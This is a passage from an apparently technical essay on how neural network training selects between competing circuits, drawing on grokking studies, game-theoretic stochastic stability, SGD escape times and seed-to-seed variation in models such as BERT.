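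In the experiments, however, the starting signals clearly mattered. The two findings are compatible because the team fitted new coefficients to each training run, so each set describes a single run and already reflects which circles won. The fits used only the first 1,000 steps, after which the learning signal reaching the embedding was negligible and weight decay drove most of the change. The curves being fitted also rise and fall together, so a negative $a_{ij}$ is weak evidence that one circle suppresses another. The experiments support the comparison with species only in that a large initial population helps and limited resources reduce the number of survivors.

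### A lottery inside each neuron

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, tracked the frequencies inside single neurons. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 512 neurons on addition modulo 23. Each neuron's input weights and output weights each start as a random mixture of waves at 11 frequencies. By the end of training, only one frequency remains in each neuron.

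The waves in the two sets of weights also line up in a particular way. If a neuron squares its input, adding a wave at $x$ to a wave at $y$ and squaring the sum produces a wave in $x+y$ with twice the original phase (its sideways shift). The output weights can use this wave only if their own phase is also doubled. Let $D$ be the mismatch between the output phase and twice the input phase. For each frequency, the sizes $\alpha$ of the input wave and $\beta$ of the output wave then change at about the rates

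$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt}=2p\,\alpha\beta\cos D,\qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt}=p\,\alpha^2\cos D$$

where $p$ is the modulus. A perfectly aligned wave grows fastest, and one whose mismatch exceeds a quarter turn shrinks. The mismatch itself moves toward zero, and it does so faster when the wave is larger.

For a wave that is already aligned, with $\alpha=\sqrt2\,\beta$ (a ratio that the equations preserve), this reduces to

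$$\frac{d\beta}{dt}=2p\,\beta^2$$

Because growth depends on the square of the size, small differences become large. If two frequencies in the same neuron start at 0.011 and 0.010, the second has reached only 0.11 when the first becomes infinite in the equation. Under exponential growth at equal rates, the first would have stayed 10 percent ahead. The equation stops describing the real network well before either value becomes infinite, but by then one frequency dominates the neuron.

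He and colleagues call this a lottery ticket mechanism because the random starting weights set each frequency's chance of winning. They proved that when every frequency in a neuron starts at the same size, the best-aligned one wins with a probability that approaches 1 as $p$ grows. Their simulations show that a larger initial size also helps, but the theorem does not cover unequal sizes. It also assumes neurons that square their input, very small starting weights, a training set containing every possible sum, and the early stage of training, when the network still gives all answers nearly equal probability. Squaring worked poorly in practice because a few well-aligned neurons grew so fast that the others stayed too small. Most of the team's experiments used rectifiers, for which the single-frequency pattern is only approximate.

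Under these assumptions, the frequencies do not affect each other. The equations for one frequency contain only its own sizes and phases, so it beats the others only by outgrowing them. This competition happens separately in each neuron, and all 11 frequencies appeared somewhere among the 512 neurons. The starting weights therefore determined which neuron carries which frequency, but not which frequencies the network uses. In Ding and colleagues' networks, by contrast, most frequencies disappeared.

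Weight decay can account for disappearances of this kind. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, derived the same independent growth from the statistics of the training data, without assuming in advance that waves matter, and added weight decay. In a one-variable version of their result, a wave of size $x$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=Cx^2-\lambda x$$

where $C$ is the strength of the learning signal and $\lambda$ that of weight decay. A wave that starts above $\lambda/C$ grows, and one that starts below it fades to zero. This is selection by basin of attraction, with a barrier of the kind found in the two-circuit model above depth 2, since a wave's contribution to the output is a product of three weights.

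Wang and colleagues varied the weight decay in a network trained on modular addition with 10 percent of the training labels replaced at random. Without weight decay, the network memorized all the training examples, including the random labels, and got none of the unseen sums right. With weight decay at 0.0001, it was almost perfect on the clean, corrupted and unseen examples. At 0.0005, it still generalized but no longer reproduced the random labels, and at 0.001 it failed to learn. During training, most neurons shrank toward zero while a few grew, each concentrated on one frequency.

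### Neurons that wait their turn

The growth equations describe the start of training, before any neuron has much effect on the error. Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, extend the account to what happens next. Their method approximates the training of two-layer networks from very small weights. It divides neurons into dormant ones, whose weights are still close to zero, and active ones. A dormant neuron $i$ has the utility

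$$U_i=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\langle f_i(x),\,r(x)\rangle\big]$$

where $f_i(x)$ is the neuron's output on example $x$, $r(x)$ is the error left by the active neurons, and the brackets mean that the two are multiplied entry by entry and summed. Utility is thus high when a neuron's output points in the same direction as the remaining error. For squared error, it is also how much the neuron would reduce the loss, to a first approximation, so it is a local version of the common payoff.

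Training then alternates between two steps. In the first, each dormant neuron's weights turn in a direction that increases its utility, independently of the other neurons, while growing slowly in size. The first neuron whose accumulated utility reaches a threshold becomes active. In the second step, all the active neurons reduce the loss together until they settle. This changes the error, which gives the dormant neurons new utilities. The loss stays nearly flat during the first step and drops during the second, so its curve looks like a staircase.

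The threshold depends on the neuron's starting norm. Cutting that norm from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the threshold from 4.6 to 6.9 if the neuron's output is a product of two weights, and from 99 to 999 if it is a product of three. A larger starting norm therefore helps a neuron far more in the three-weight case, which includes the squaring networks used for modular addition.

In modular addition, Kunin and colleagues found that the way the numbers are encoded can also set the order of learning. When they built the inputs from three waves with strengths 10, 5 and 2.5, the network learned the waves from strongest to weakest. Their lower bound on the waiting time grows with the inverse cube of a wave's strength, so halving the strength multiplies the bound by eight. When each number is encoded as a bare symbol, all frequencies are equally strong in the input, so the starting weights determine which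 is learned first.

But the first frequency to finish removes only its own share of the error. The utility of the remaining frequencies stays the same, so a network with enough neurons learns them all, and the race determines only their order. Attention heads in a simplified transformer, by contrast, do compete to reduce the same error. All the dormant heads start to align with the strongest pattern in the data that no active head has captured. The first to cross its threshold learns that pattern, and the rest start to align with the next one. But the heads are interchangeable, so the network computes the same function whichever head learns a pattern first.

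Kunin and colleagues proved that their method matches gradient flow only for one very simple type of network, as the starting weights approach zero. In their other cases, they support the match with numerical results or agreement with earlier theory. They also note that real loss curves do not always have visible steps.

### Shared pathways learn faster

Learning speed can also depend on the network's design. Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022), in *The Neural Race Reduction*, studied networks with $M$ groups of inputs and $M$ groups of outputs, where each of the $M^2$ combinations is a separate task. Switches set by hand determined the route for each task. Every task could have its own pathway through the hidden layer, or several tasks could share one.

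If $P$ tasks share a pathway, the strength $B_2$ of its hidden layer changes at the rate

$$\tau\frac{dB_2}{dt}=\frac{P}{M^2}\,B_1^2\,\big(S-B_2B_1^2D\big)$$

where $B_1$ is the strength of the input and output layers, $S$ measures how strongly inputs and outputs are related in the data, $D$ here measures the variation of the inputs, and $\tau$ sets the time scale. The last bracket is again the remaining error. With ten input and ten output groups, the factor $P/M^2$ is 1 for a pathway that all 100 tasks share and 0.01 for a pathway with one task. A shared pathway gets a learning signal from every task that uses it, so it fits the data first and comes to dominate.

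Once the hidden layer represents inputs from every group in the same way, the network can connect an input group to an output group even if the two were never paired in training. In simulations, shared pathways won reliably when training covered about 40 percent of the combinations. Saxe and colleagues found a similar level with rotated images of handwritten digits and everyday objects. The result depended on small starting weights. Networks that started with large weights also fitted their training tasks but failed on the untrained combinations.

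Here the solution learned fastest also generalizes, but in grokking the memorizing circuit forms first, so learning speed alone does not favor good or bad solutions.

### Contest or race

A leading circuit can hold back another by removing the error that the other would learn from. This happens in the equations for $m$ and $g$ and in the race between pathways, but not in the analyses by He and colleagues and Kunin and colleagues, where the frequencies grow independently. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named the effect gradient starvation. In one of its experiments, dog pictures were made brighter and cat pictures darker, and a network learned to tell them apart by brightness alone, although whiskers and body shapes were still visible. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes a smaller case, in which a slight shift of the data points allowed a network to separate two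 classes along the horizontal axis. The network then ignored the vertical axis, which it had used before the shift.

Circuits that limit each other's growth in this way are still players in the game with a common payoff, where they are substitutes. But until the leader has noticeably reduced the error, each circuit grows as it would alone, so starting strengths and learning speeds are enough to predict the winner. Calling the circuits players doesn't improve that prediction. They compete in a stronger sense only if they affect each other's growth before that point, for example by pulling a shared layer toward different jobs.

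Some evolutionary models assume such competition. *Pruning as Evolution* uses growth relative to the population average, so a redundant group of parameters can shrink even while it contributes to the output. Ordinary gradient descent makes no such comparison. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) assigns the strategies to training examples. These examples drive two subnetworks to different degrees, so the subnetworks are more like options than players.

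An experiment could distinguish a race from a contest by training two copies of a network from the same starting weights, except that one circuit's weights are deleted from the second copy before training. In a race, the other circuit would grow identically in both copies until the error begins to fall, whereas in a contest its growth would differ from the beginning. A further test would keep both circuits but calculate the slower one's learning signal as if the faster one contributed nothing to the output. If the slower circuit then grows normally, the remaining error was the only link between them.

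Ding and colleagues' deletion experiments come close to the first test. When they left only the strongest eventual survivor in the starting embedding, other frequencies grew back from zero and the network ended with four circles. When they left the two strongest, those two were enough to bring the loss down to about 0.0000001, so three circles are not necessary. When they left two randomly chosen frequencies, those were not enough, and at least three circles survived. New circles appeared when the existing ones left too much error, as a race predicts. In another test, two frequencies started large and the rest near zero. The larger one always survived, even as the second became nearly as strong and survived more often. This is evidence against mutual exclusion, but it does not rule out a contest, because the team recorded only which circles survived and not whether their early growth changed.

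A strategy that is learned first can also be replaced later. In Singh and colleagues' network, in-context learning appeared first but was then replaced by the slower strategy, because that strategy could still lower the loss. *Grokking Can Be Steered* provides evidence that single neurons can also drop out after being used early. In its standard network for addition modulo 31, nearly all 256 neurons in the first hidden layer were in use when the network had just fitted its training examples. The effective number then fell to about 154 during the delay before generalization. The neurons that dropped out were those whose learning signal was weak compared with weight decay.

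When every neuron received a learning signal of the same size, about 254 neurons stayed in use. The network learned the same algorithm, but its test accuracy was about two percentage points lower. Making this change after grokking spread the finished circuit over more neurons again, and test accuracy stayed above 95 percent throughout. Losing the early competition had therefore not permanently excluded the unused neurons. However, the change also altered the balance between learning signal and weight decay, which changed the resting states, so the experiment does not show that the original concentrated circuit was unstable under its own learning rule.

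## Selection by random noise in training

A head start decides the outcome only as long as the network stays in the basin where it began. Training on random batches of examples adds an error to every step, and some of these errors push the weights uphill. Given enough steps, a run of such errors can carry the network over the ridge between two minima. A metastable state is one that lasts a long time but gives way to a large enough disturbance. If noise can carry the network over every ridge, the time it spends in each minimum eventually stops depending on where training began.

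### Six mistakes or sixteen

Game theorists faced the same problem with populations that have several equilibria. In 1990, Foster and Young's *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics* defined stochastic stability for systems under constant random shocks. A state is stochastically stable if the share of time the system spends there stays above zero as the shocks become vanishingly rare. This is a stricter condition than being an attractor, which only requires the system to return after small disturbances. In 1993, Kandori, Mailath and Rob, and separately Young, showed how to find such states by counting mistakes.

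Take a stag hunt with 20 hunters who each respond in every round to the share of stag hunters in the round before. Hunting stag is the better reply if that share is above 3/4, or 15 hunters. Each hunter picks the worse reply by mistake with probability $\varepsilon$. If everyone is hunting hare, 16 hunters have to make a mistake in the same round before stag becomes the better reply, whereas 6 mistakes are enough to make hare the better reply when everyone is hunting stag.

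With $\varepsilon$ at 1 percent, six or more mistakes coincide about once in 30 million rounds, and sixteen coincide about once in $2\times10^{28}$ rounds. The population therefore spends nearly all its time hunting hare. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the odds that it is hunting stag fall roughly as $\varepsilon^{10}$. Only the hare state is stochastically stable, although both states are attractors.

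By the same numbers, a population that starts out hunting stag will probably still be doing so after a million rounds. This is a weakness of the method, because its long-run prediction is wrong for anyone who watches for less time than that. In *Coalitional stochastic stability*, Newton (2008) lists long convergence times among the known problems of stochastic stability.

### Why a shared loss changes the answer

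Hare wins in the stag hunt because a mismatch hurts only the player hunting stag. Two circuits that share one loss can't have this asymmetry, because a mismatch raises the loss equally for both.

Suppose two players each choose A or B and always receive the same payoff:

| | Second player chooses A | Second player chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| First player chooses A | $a$ | $c$ |
| First player chooses B | $d$ | $b$ |

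Suppose $a > b$ and both mismatches give payoffs below $b$. Then A-A and B-B are both equilibria, and A-A is the better one. If the mismatches give the same payoff ($c=d$), a player whose partner is equally likely to choose either option expects $(a+c)/2$ from A and $(b+c)/2$ from B. A is therefore the better choice, so the payoff-dominant equilibrium is also risk dominant.

If $c$ and $d$ differ, game theorists multiply the two players' losses from deviating alone. The product is $(a-c)(a-d)$ at A-A and $(b-c)(b-d)$ at B-B. Both factors are larger at A-A, so the conclusion is the same. The classic reason for ending up in the worse equilibrium therefore doesn't apply to games with two players, two options and a common payoff.

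With a third player, random mistakes can again favor the equilibrium with the lower payoff. Suppose three players reconsider their choices one at a time, and each receives 10 if nobody chooses B, 0 if one player does, 5 if two do and 9 if all three do. Starting from all A, a single mistake drops the payoff to 0. If one of the other two players reconsiders next, switching to B raises it to 5, and the third player then switches to get 9. Starting from all B, a single mistake lowers the payoff to 5, but the player who made it does best to switch back, and neither of the others gains by switching to A. Leaving all B therefore takes two mistakes, while one can be enough to leave all A, so counting mistakes selects all B despite its lower payoff.

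That result assumes that all mistakes are equally likely, however much payoff they lose. Suppose instead that mistakes become exponentially rarer as the payoff lost increases. Leaving all A then takes one mistake that loses 10, while leaving all B takes two mistakes that lose 4 and 5, a total of 9, so all A is now harder to leave. Both routes pass through the same low point, and all A is further above it because it has the higher payoff. Whether noise favors the better equilibrium therefore depends on the type of noise as well as the payoffs.

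### Where stochastic gradient descent spends its time

Mistake counting needs a finite list of states, but weights vary continuously. Approximating them with a finite list can change which states are stochastically stable. Newton's *Stochastic stability on general state spaces* describes processes whose stochastically stable states differ from those of any reasonable finite approximation.

A theorem for gradient descent itself avoids the problem. Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2024), in *What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?*, study the update

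$$\theta_{n+1}=\theta_n-\eta\,\big(\nabla L(\theta_n)+Z_n\big)$$

where $\eta$ is a fixed step size and $Z_n$ is a random error that averages to zero. They assign a cost to each move between resting points, which measures how improbable a sequence of errors has to be to push the network there against the gradient. Moving downhill is free. The energy $E_i$ of a resting point is the lowest total cost of a set of moves that leads to it from all the others. With two minima, the energy of each is simply the cost of reaching it from the other.

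They proved that, for small steps, the long-run share of time near resting point $i$ is approximately proportional to

$$e^{-E_i/\eta}$$

As the step size shrinks, the network spends nearly all its time at the point with the lowest energy, which corresponds to the stochastically stable state. The noise does not select saddle points, because for each one the network visits some minimum exponentially more often.

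If the noise is Gaussian (bell-shaped) with the same variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction and at every point, then $E_i=2L_i/\sigma^2$ up to a constant, where $L_i$ is the corresponding loss, so energy is lowest where loss is lowest. This is the continuous version of the game in which mistakes that reduce payoff more are rarer, and the result holds for any number of circuits.

With other kinds of noise, the network can spend most of its time at a minimum that is not the deepest. Azizian and colleagues consider a model in which the noise grows with the loss, as earlier experiments found in deep networks. The noise then fades as the network settles into a minimum, and how much time the network spends there depends more on how flat the minimum is than on how deep it is.

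In a close parallel from game theory, Bergin and Lipman proved in 1996 that if the probability of a mistake may depend on the current state, a suitable choice of these probabilities can make any strict equilibrium (one in which each player would lose by deviating alone) stochastically stable. Suppose that the 20 hunters make mistakes with probability $\varepsilon$ when hare prevails but only $\varepsilon^3$ when stag does. The six mistakes needed to leave stag then have a probability of the order of $\varepsilon^{18}$, which is less than the $\varepsilon^{16}$ for the sixteen needed to leave hare, so stag is selected. The result holds even when all players share the same payoff. Predicting which circuit noise favors therefore requires measuring the noise near each of the competing states.

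Real training also often violates the theorem's conditions. The theorem requires noise in every direction of parameter space, but sampling from $n$ training examples produces errors in at most $n-1$ independent directions, and most networks have far more parameters than that. It also requires a smooth loss, which rules out rectifiers, and a constant step size, while many training runs reduce the step size toward the end. Azizian and colleagues point out that when the step size shrinks to zero, the final state depends heavily on the starting point, and they know of no result that describes the long-run distribution in that case.

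### One low barrier and one high one

The two-circuit model at depth 4 has a memorizing state and a generalizing state, both of them stable without noise. To find the barrier between them, hold the total strength at 12 and move it gradually from one circuit to the other. The cross-entropy depends only on the total, so it stays constant. The penalty is

$$0.0025\sqrt{w_G}+0.01\sqrt{12-w_G}$$

| Strength of generalizing circuit | Strength of memorizing circuit | Penalty |
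|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 0.0346 |
| 0.71 | 11.29 | 0.0357 |
| 12 | 0 | 0.0087 |

The middle row shows the top of the ridge. The barrier to leaving memorization is about 0.001, and the barrier to leaving generalization is about 0.027, 25 times as high. Letting the total strength adjust along the way changes either barrier by less than 0.0003.

Every training example in the model gets the same logits, so every batch produces the same gradient, and sampling adds no noise. Noise has to be added by hand. With uniform Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the rate of escape over a barrier of height $\Delta L$ falls exponentially with $2\Delta L/\sigma^2$. The barrier out of the generalizing state is 25 times as high as the barrier out of the memorizing state, so uniform noise strongly favors the generalizing circuit. Noise that is weaker around the memorizing state could favor the memorizing circuit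 instead, but its variance around the generalizing state would have to be more than about 25 times as large, or its typical size about five times as large.

The barriers also depend on how efficient the circuits are. If memorizing became as efficient as generalizing, which happens at the critical dataset size, both barriers would be about 0.0036 and uniform noise would favor neither state. The barrier to leaving memorization would then be more than three times as high as in the example, so the model predicts much longer delays close to the critical size. Networks did take very long to generalize near that size in Varma and colleagues' experiments. But when the circuits are almost equally efficient, the slope from one to the other is also flatter, which would slow down training even without a barrier.

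### How long an escape takes

A long-run distribution matters in practice only if training lasts long enough to approach it. In a later paper, Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2025), in *The global convergence time of stochastic gradient descent in non-convex landscapes*, estimate how many steps gradient descent needs to reach the lowest minimum. When noise has to lift the network over a barrier of height $\Delta L$, and the noise is Gaussian and uniform, the average number of steps grows roughly as

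$$\exp\!\left(\frac{2\,\Delta L}{\eta\,\sigma^2}\right)$$

They checked this on a surface with three minima, starting near the middle one. The route to the lowest minimum crosses a single ridge, but in some runs the noise first carried the process the other way, into a deeper trap. These runs took so long that they dominated the average, so a minimum that most runs never visit can determine the average training time. The barrier in the formula is therefore the one the process must cross to leave the trap. Over 500 runs at each step size, the average time grew with $1/\eta$ almost exactly as predicted.

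In the two-circuit model, suppose the noise level makes this exponential factor 100 for leaving memorization. The factor for leaving generalization is then about $100^{25}$, or $10^{50}$. In a million training steps, the network could easily switch from memorization to generalization but would, for practical purposes, never switch back. The long-run distribution therefore correctly predicts where the network ends up, whichever state it starts in.

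Halving the step size doubles the exponent, so the factor of 100 becomes 10,000. Halving it again gives 100 million, which makes the escape time longer than almost any training run. The long-run distribution still favors the generalizing circuit, but a network that memorized first will still be memorizing when training stops, so the starting point decides the outcome. A higher barrier has the same effect. Any claim that noise selects a circuit therefore needs an estimate of the escape time.

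### A network trapped on purpose

Ersoy and Wiesner measured such escape times in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, published in June 2026. They used deep linear networks, which only multiply their input by several weight matrices in a row. Their loss can split into separate terms, one for each feature in the data. As in the two-circuit model, the loss can have several minima when the depth is above 2. Over a range of weight decay, a feature then has two stable states, learned and not learned.

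Their main network had three layers and 170 parameters, and the data had one stronger and one weaker feature. The team first trained the network with weight decay just strong enough to wipe out the weaker feature, then lowered the weight decay to a level at which a network could learn both. The network stayed trapped, ignoring the weaker feature for about 5,500 epochs before learning it abruptly. A network that started from random weights under the same conditions learned both features in about 10 epochs. One that started with neither feature took more than 7,000 epochs to learn the first and more than 10,000 to learn both.

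Next, they varied the learning rate from 0.0005 to 0.005. The Arrhenius law, which chemists use for reaction rates, predicts that the logarithm of the escape time rises linearly with the barrier height divided by the temperature. In stochastic gradient descent, the learning rate divided by the batch size acts as the temperature. The average times at five learning rates fit a straight line with an $R^2$ of 0.991, where 1 is a perfect fit.

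This is good evidence for escape by noise, but it is less decisive than it looks. Even if there were no barrier and the time were inversely proportional to the learning rate, a straight line through the same five points would have an $R^2$ of 0.91.

The height of the barrier is also uncertain. Ersoy and Wiesner calculate a barrier of 0.003 along the lowest route out of the trap, but the slope of their fitted line implies 0.15. They attribute the difference to the many other directions in which the network can move. But in the escape formula they use, those directions multiply the escape time by a factor that does not depend on temperature, which shifts the line without changing its slope.

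The value of 0.003 also appears to be an error. At their settings, their equation for the resting points puts the top of the barrier at a feature strength of about 0.09, not the 0.41 they report, which makes the barrier about 0.03. The same equations give the learned state a slightly higher total loss than the trapped one. The network still moved to the learned state, so either the simulation scaled its loss differently from the formula or the noise favored the state with the higher loss, which the theorem on long-run distributions allows.

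The larger gap for circuits is that no network in these experiments memorized its training data. A linear network cannot store the answers to noisy data, and in the main runs the training and test errors stayed close together. The team did produce a delayed drop in test error by training a trapped network on only 25 examples. Its test error stayed high for about 1,500 epochs before falling, but its training error never reached zero.

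The random start is also a problem for the comparison, because ordinary grokking begins from random weights, and random weights avoided the trap here. Explaining grokking this way would require showing that fast memorization puts a network into a metastable state without anyone arranging it.

### Is there a barrier to cross?

Researchers have compared grokking to two ways a physical system can change state late and suddenly. In a first-order transition, such as water vapor condensing, two distinct states compete, and the favored one changes at a critical point. A glass forms when a liquid cools too fast for its molecules to find their best arrangement. The molecules then move slowly toward that arrangement, with no single barrier holding them back.

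The comparison with condensation comes from Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*. They trained networks by gradient descent with added random noise until the distribution of weights stopped changing. One task was to imitate a function with a simple linear part and a harder cubic part. They compared ensembles of 200 networks at different noise levels. At high noise, every neuron's weights fluctuated around zero along the target's direction. Below a critical noise level, some neurons jumped to a second state aligned with the target while others stayed in the first, like droplets forming in vapor. Their calculations for modular addition showed the same pattern.

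This is selection by noise, one neuron at a time, but the change occurs as the experimenter varies the noise, the amount of data or the width of the network, not as training goes on. A theory of the final distribution identifies the favored state but does not explain the delay before a network reaches it. Rubin and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation also removes the gap between training and test performance, although they found the same jump in what the neurons learned when they used finite datasets.

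In *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025) searched for the barrier directly. They trained a one-layer transformer on arithmetic modulo 67 and estimated the entropy, which is the logarithm of the volume of parameter space, for each combination of training loss and test accuracy. If a barrier separated memorization from generalization, networks with low training loss and intermediate test accuracy should be rare. They found no such shortage. The most common test accuracy at each training loss also changed smoothly as they considered lower losses. They conclude that grokking is not a first-order transition and that the memorizing network is slow to change but not metastable.

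Their map reduces hundreds of thousands of parameters to two numbers, which limits what it can rule out. Even if many networks have 50 percent accuracy, a memorizing network may have to pass through higher loss to reach them. Their loss also includes only the cross-entropy, not weight decay. In the two-circuit model, the cross-entropy is the same all the way across and the whole barrier comes from the weight decay penalty, so a map of this kind would not show it.

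Zhang and colleagues suggest that they and Rubin's team disagree because their networks and data differ. The teams also asked different questions. One varied the conditions and looked at the final distribution, while the other kept them fixed and looked for an obstacle along the way.

Mathematical theory can also explain slow movement without a barrier, and the explanation doesn't require noise. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir, 2025) analyzes gradient flow with very weak weight decay, of strength $\lambda$. The network first fits the training data as if there were no weight decay. At a time of order $1/\lambda$, it begins to drift slowly among the solutions that fit the data, toward those with smaller weights. Making weight decay ten times weaker should therefore make grokking take about ten times as long. In the multi-task networks described earlier,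 it took about 7.5 times as long.

Two papers from 2026 examine the shape of the loss around the network during the delay. In *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, Xu (2026) measured curvature by taking two gradient steps on different batches, repeating them in the opposite order, and comparing the results. On a flat or evenly sloping surface, the order makes no difference. In all 12 runs that grokked at the standard learning rate, the difference began to grow 600 to 1,600 steps before the network generalized. Xu describes the network as confined in a metastable state by walls of curvature. However, steep rises in the loss on either side of the network's path don't show that the loss also rises along the path.

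Two of Xu's other results are evidence against escape by noise. Pushing the weights at regular intervals, either in random directions or along directions of high curvature, did not make any of 27 runs grok sooner. If grokking depended on a chance push from noise, stronger pushes should have helped, though occasional pushes may not act like continuous noise.

The second result is that the average time to grok fell from about 136,000 steps to about 200 as the learning rate rose from 0.00003 to 0.01, roughly in inverse proportion. An exponential escape law would produce a far greater range. Under such a law, if waiting for noise multiplied the time by only 2.7 at the highest rate, it would multiply the time by about $10^{144}$ at the lowest. These networks therefore faced either no barrier or one too low to matter.

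Acharya and Dhakal (2026), in *Grokking as a Variance-Limited Phase Transition*, propose that too large a step size, rather than a barrier in the loss, can keep a network from settling in the generalizing solution. Gradient descent overshoots a minimum and moves away unless its step size is below 2 divided by the curvature there. They found that the generalizing solution for addition modulo 41 lies in a basin whose curvature is about 721 times the limit set by the step size at the start of training. Their optimizer, AdamW, divides each step by the recent size of the gradients, so once the gradients had fluctuated enough, the steps became small enough for the network to stay in the basin.

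Every step used the whole training set, so sampling noise plays no part in this, despite the word "variance" in the title. A separate test used plain gradient descent with random noise added equally in all directions. Accuracy on unseen sums reached 60 to 80 percent, better than without the noise, but the network never generalized fully. Because this test also replaced AdamW, it is unclear whether the kind of noise or the missing rescaling prevented full generalization.

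Their sharp generalizing basin seems to conflict with the finding of Zhang and colleagues that generalizing networks take up more of parameter space at low loss. Both can be true, because many narrow basins can have a large total volume. But if noise fades as the loss falls, the time a network spends in a basin depends mainly on the basin's shape, so a sharp generalizing solution would be at a disadvantage to a flatter one even if its loss were lower.

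Varying the batch size separates escape from drift more cleanly than varying the learning rate, which also changes how fast the network moves downhill. With the learning rate fixed, larger batches reduce the noise and leave the average gradient unchanged. Escape over a barrier should take exponentially longer as the batch grows, and should never happen when every step uses all the data. Drift should take about the same number of steps at any batch size. Nanda and colleagues have already observed the full-data case, in which their network grokked without any sampling noise.

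## What selection implies for consistent and predictable behavior

A user sees only the network's answers, not which circuit has won. A network is consistent, or coherent, to the degree that one rule or one set of preferences describes its answers across situations. Training is predictable to the degree that runs with different seeds produce networks that give similar answers. These properties are easy to confuse, but either can occur without the other. A network can always follow one rule even though another seed would have produced a different rule. Training can also lead to the same answers from every seed when no single rule describes those answers.

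### From resting states to answers

Suppose a generalizing and a memorizing circuit agree on every training example but favor different answers on a new input $x$. Let $a(x)$ and $b(x)$ be how strongly they respond to that input per unit of strength. If their outputs add, the network gives the generalizing circuit's answer when

$$w_G\,a(x) > w_M\,b(x)$$

Training fixes the strengths $w_G$ and $w_M$, but the circuits' responses $a$ and $b$ vary with the input, so which circuit decides can depend on the input if both remain. If one has displaced the other, the remaining circuit decides every case. In the two-circuit model at depth 1.2, the generalizing circuit ends up eight times as strong as the memorizing one. The memorizing circuit then prevails only where it responds more than eight times as strongly, perhaps on inputs that closely resemble a stored example. Coexistence alone does not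 make behavior shift, because the stronger circuit would always decide if both responded equally to all new inputs.

Predictability depends on the number of resting states. With a single minimum, all fully trained networks have the same mixture and switch from one rule to another at the same inputs. At depth 4, different seeds can produce different circuits, though these agree on the training examples. Without weight decay, a continuum of mixtures can be resting states, and the starting weights determine which one a network reaches.

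| Resting states | One network on new inputs | Networks from different seeds |
|---|---|---|
| One minimum, one circuit left | One rule throughout | Same rule |
| One minimum, both circuits left | Rule can depend on the input | Switch at the same inputs |
| Several minima, one circuit in each | One rule throughout | Different rules |
| A continuum of mixtures | Rule can depend on the input | Switch at different inputs |

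An average over seeds cannot show whether each network settled on one rule or a mixture of rules. If 50 networks average 40 percent on new data, 20 of them might score 100 percent and 30 zero, or all 50 might score 40 percent. Even individual scores can be misleading if training stopped early, because a network still switching from one rule to another looks like a mixture.

A network's behavior can be predictable even when the circuits behind it are not. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) compared versions of the small language model Pythia-14M that differed only in their random seed. Their ability to distinguish the senses of ambiguous words developed similarly, but the attention heads it relied on were in different layers.

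### One hundred versions of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned BERT 100 times on the sentence-inference task that Bhaskar and colleagues later used. Every run used the same pre-trained weights and training data, and the runs differed only in the starting weights of the small classifier on top and the order of the examples.

On ordinary test sentences, all 100 runs scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent, and pairs of runs agreed on 93.1 percent of the labels on average. Accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 percent on trick sentences with subject and object swapped, and from 4 to 76 percent on those with a prepositional phrase. Every run scored 4 percent or less on passive sentences such as "The student was stopped by the doctor," from which the model must not infer that the student stopped the doctor. All the runs had learned the same mistake,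 so unfamiliar data does not always reveal differences between seeds.

The runs agreed on familiar data and varied on new data, as expected if training has several equilibria. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many minima that attract training equally. But if each run had fully adopted either the shortcut or the correct rule, every score would be near 0 or 100 percent. Given the average of 19 percent on swapped sentences, the standard deviation would then be about 39 points. It was 17, and the best run reached only 66 percent. The runs therefore differed mostly in how often they handled a swap correctly, which looks more like mixing the shortcut and the correct rule in different proportions than choosing one of them.

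Some evidence suggests that separate minima are also involved. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues sorted the 100 networks by whether a path of low loss connects their weights, which gave almost the same two groups as sorting them by accuracy on the trick sentences. The loss may therefore have several basins, each holding a mixture. However, a ridge of high loss between two networks does not show which circuits they use, and Bhaskar and colleagues found that shortcut and general behavior in BERT share a core of attention heads. The runs may differ in what they added to that core, without a shortcut circuit and a general one ever competing.

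### A grammar rule that depends on the data

McCoy and colleagues could not control how the training data favored each rule. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) controlled this in *Sometimes I am a Tree* by using an artificial language. They trained transformers to turn statements into questions, which in English means moving a verb such as "does" to the front. In "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the correct, hierarchical rule moves "does" because it is the main verb's auxiliary, and a simpler, linear rule moves "doesn't" because it comes first. They chose training questions for which both rules give the same result, then tested the networks on sentences where the rules differ. A network scores 100 percent on this test if it follows the hierarchical rule and 0 if it follows the linear one.

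The networks also had to copy statements. Every copied statement is compatible with both question rules, but the type of statement still determined which rule the networks learned. When none of the copied statements had a clause inserted in the middle, none of the 50 seeds learned the hierarchical rule. When all of them did, the networks strongly tended to learn it. In both cases, all the networks were perfect on familiar questions. Statements with inserted clauses require a network to track which subject belongs to which verb, and Qin and colleagues argue that a tree structure is the more efficient way to do this. In game theory terms, the copying task raises the payoff of building the machinery behind the hierarchical rule, which question formation can then use with little addition.

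With mixed data, the outcome depended on the seed. All runs whose test accuracy had stopped fluctuating ended at about 0 or 100 percent, and both outcomes occurred when 10 percent of the copied statements favored the linear rule. This is the clearest case of the third row of the table, in which each network follows one rule but different seeds lead to different rules. However, the two clusters are clear only without the unstable runs, whose accuracy on the test sentences swung up and down for much of training even though their training loss and accuracy on familiar questions stayed steady.

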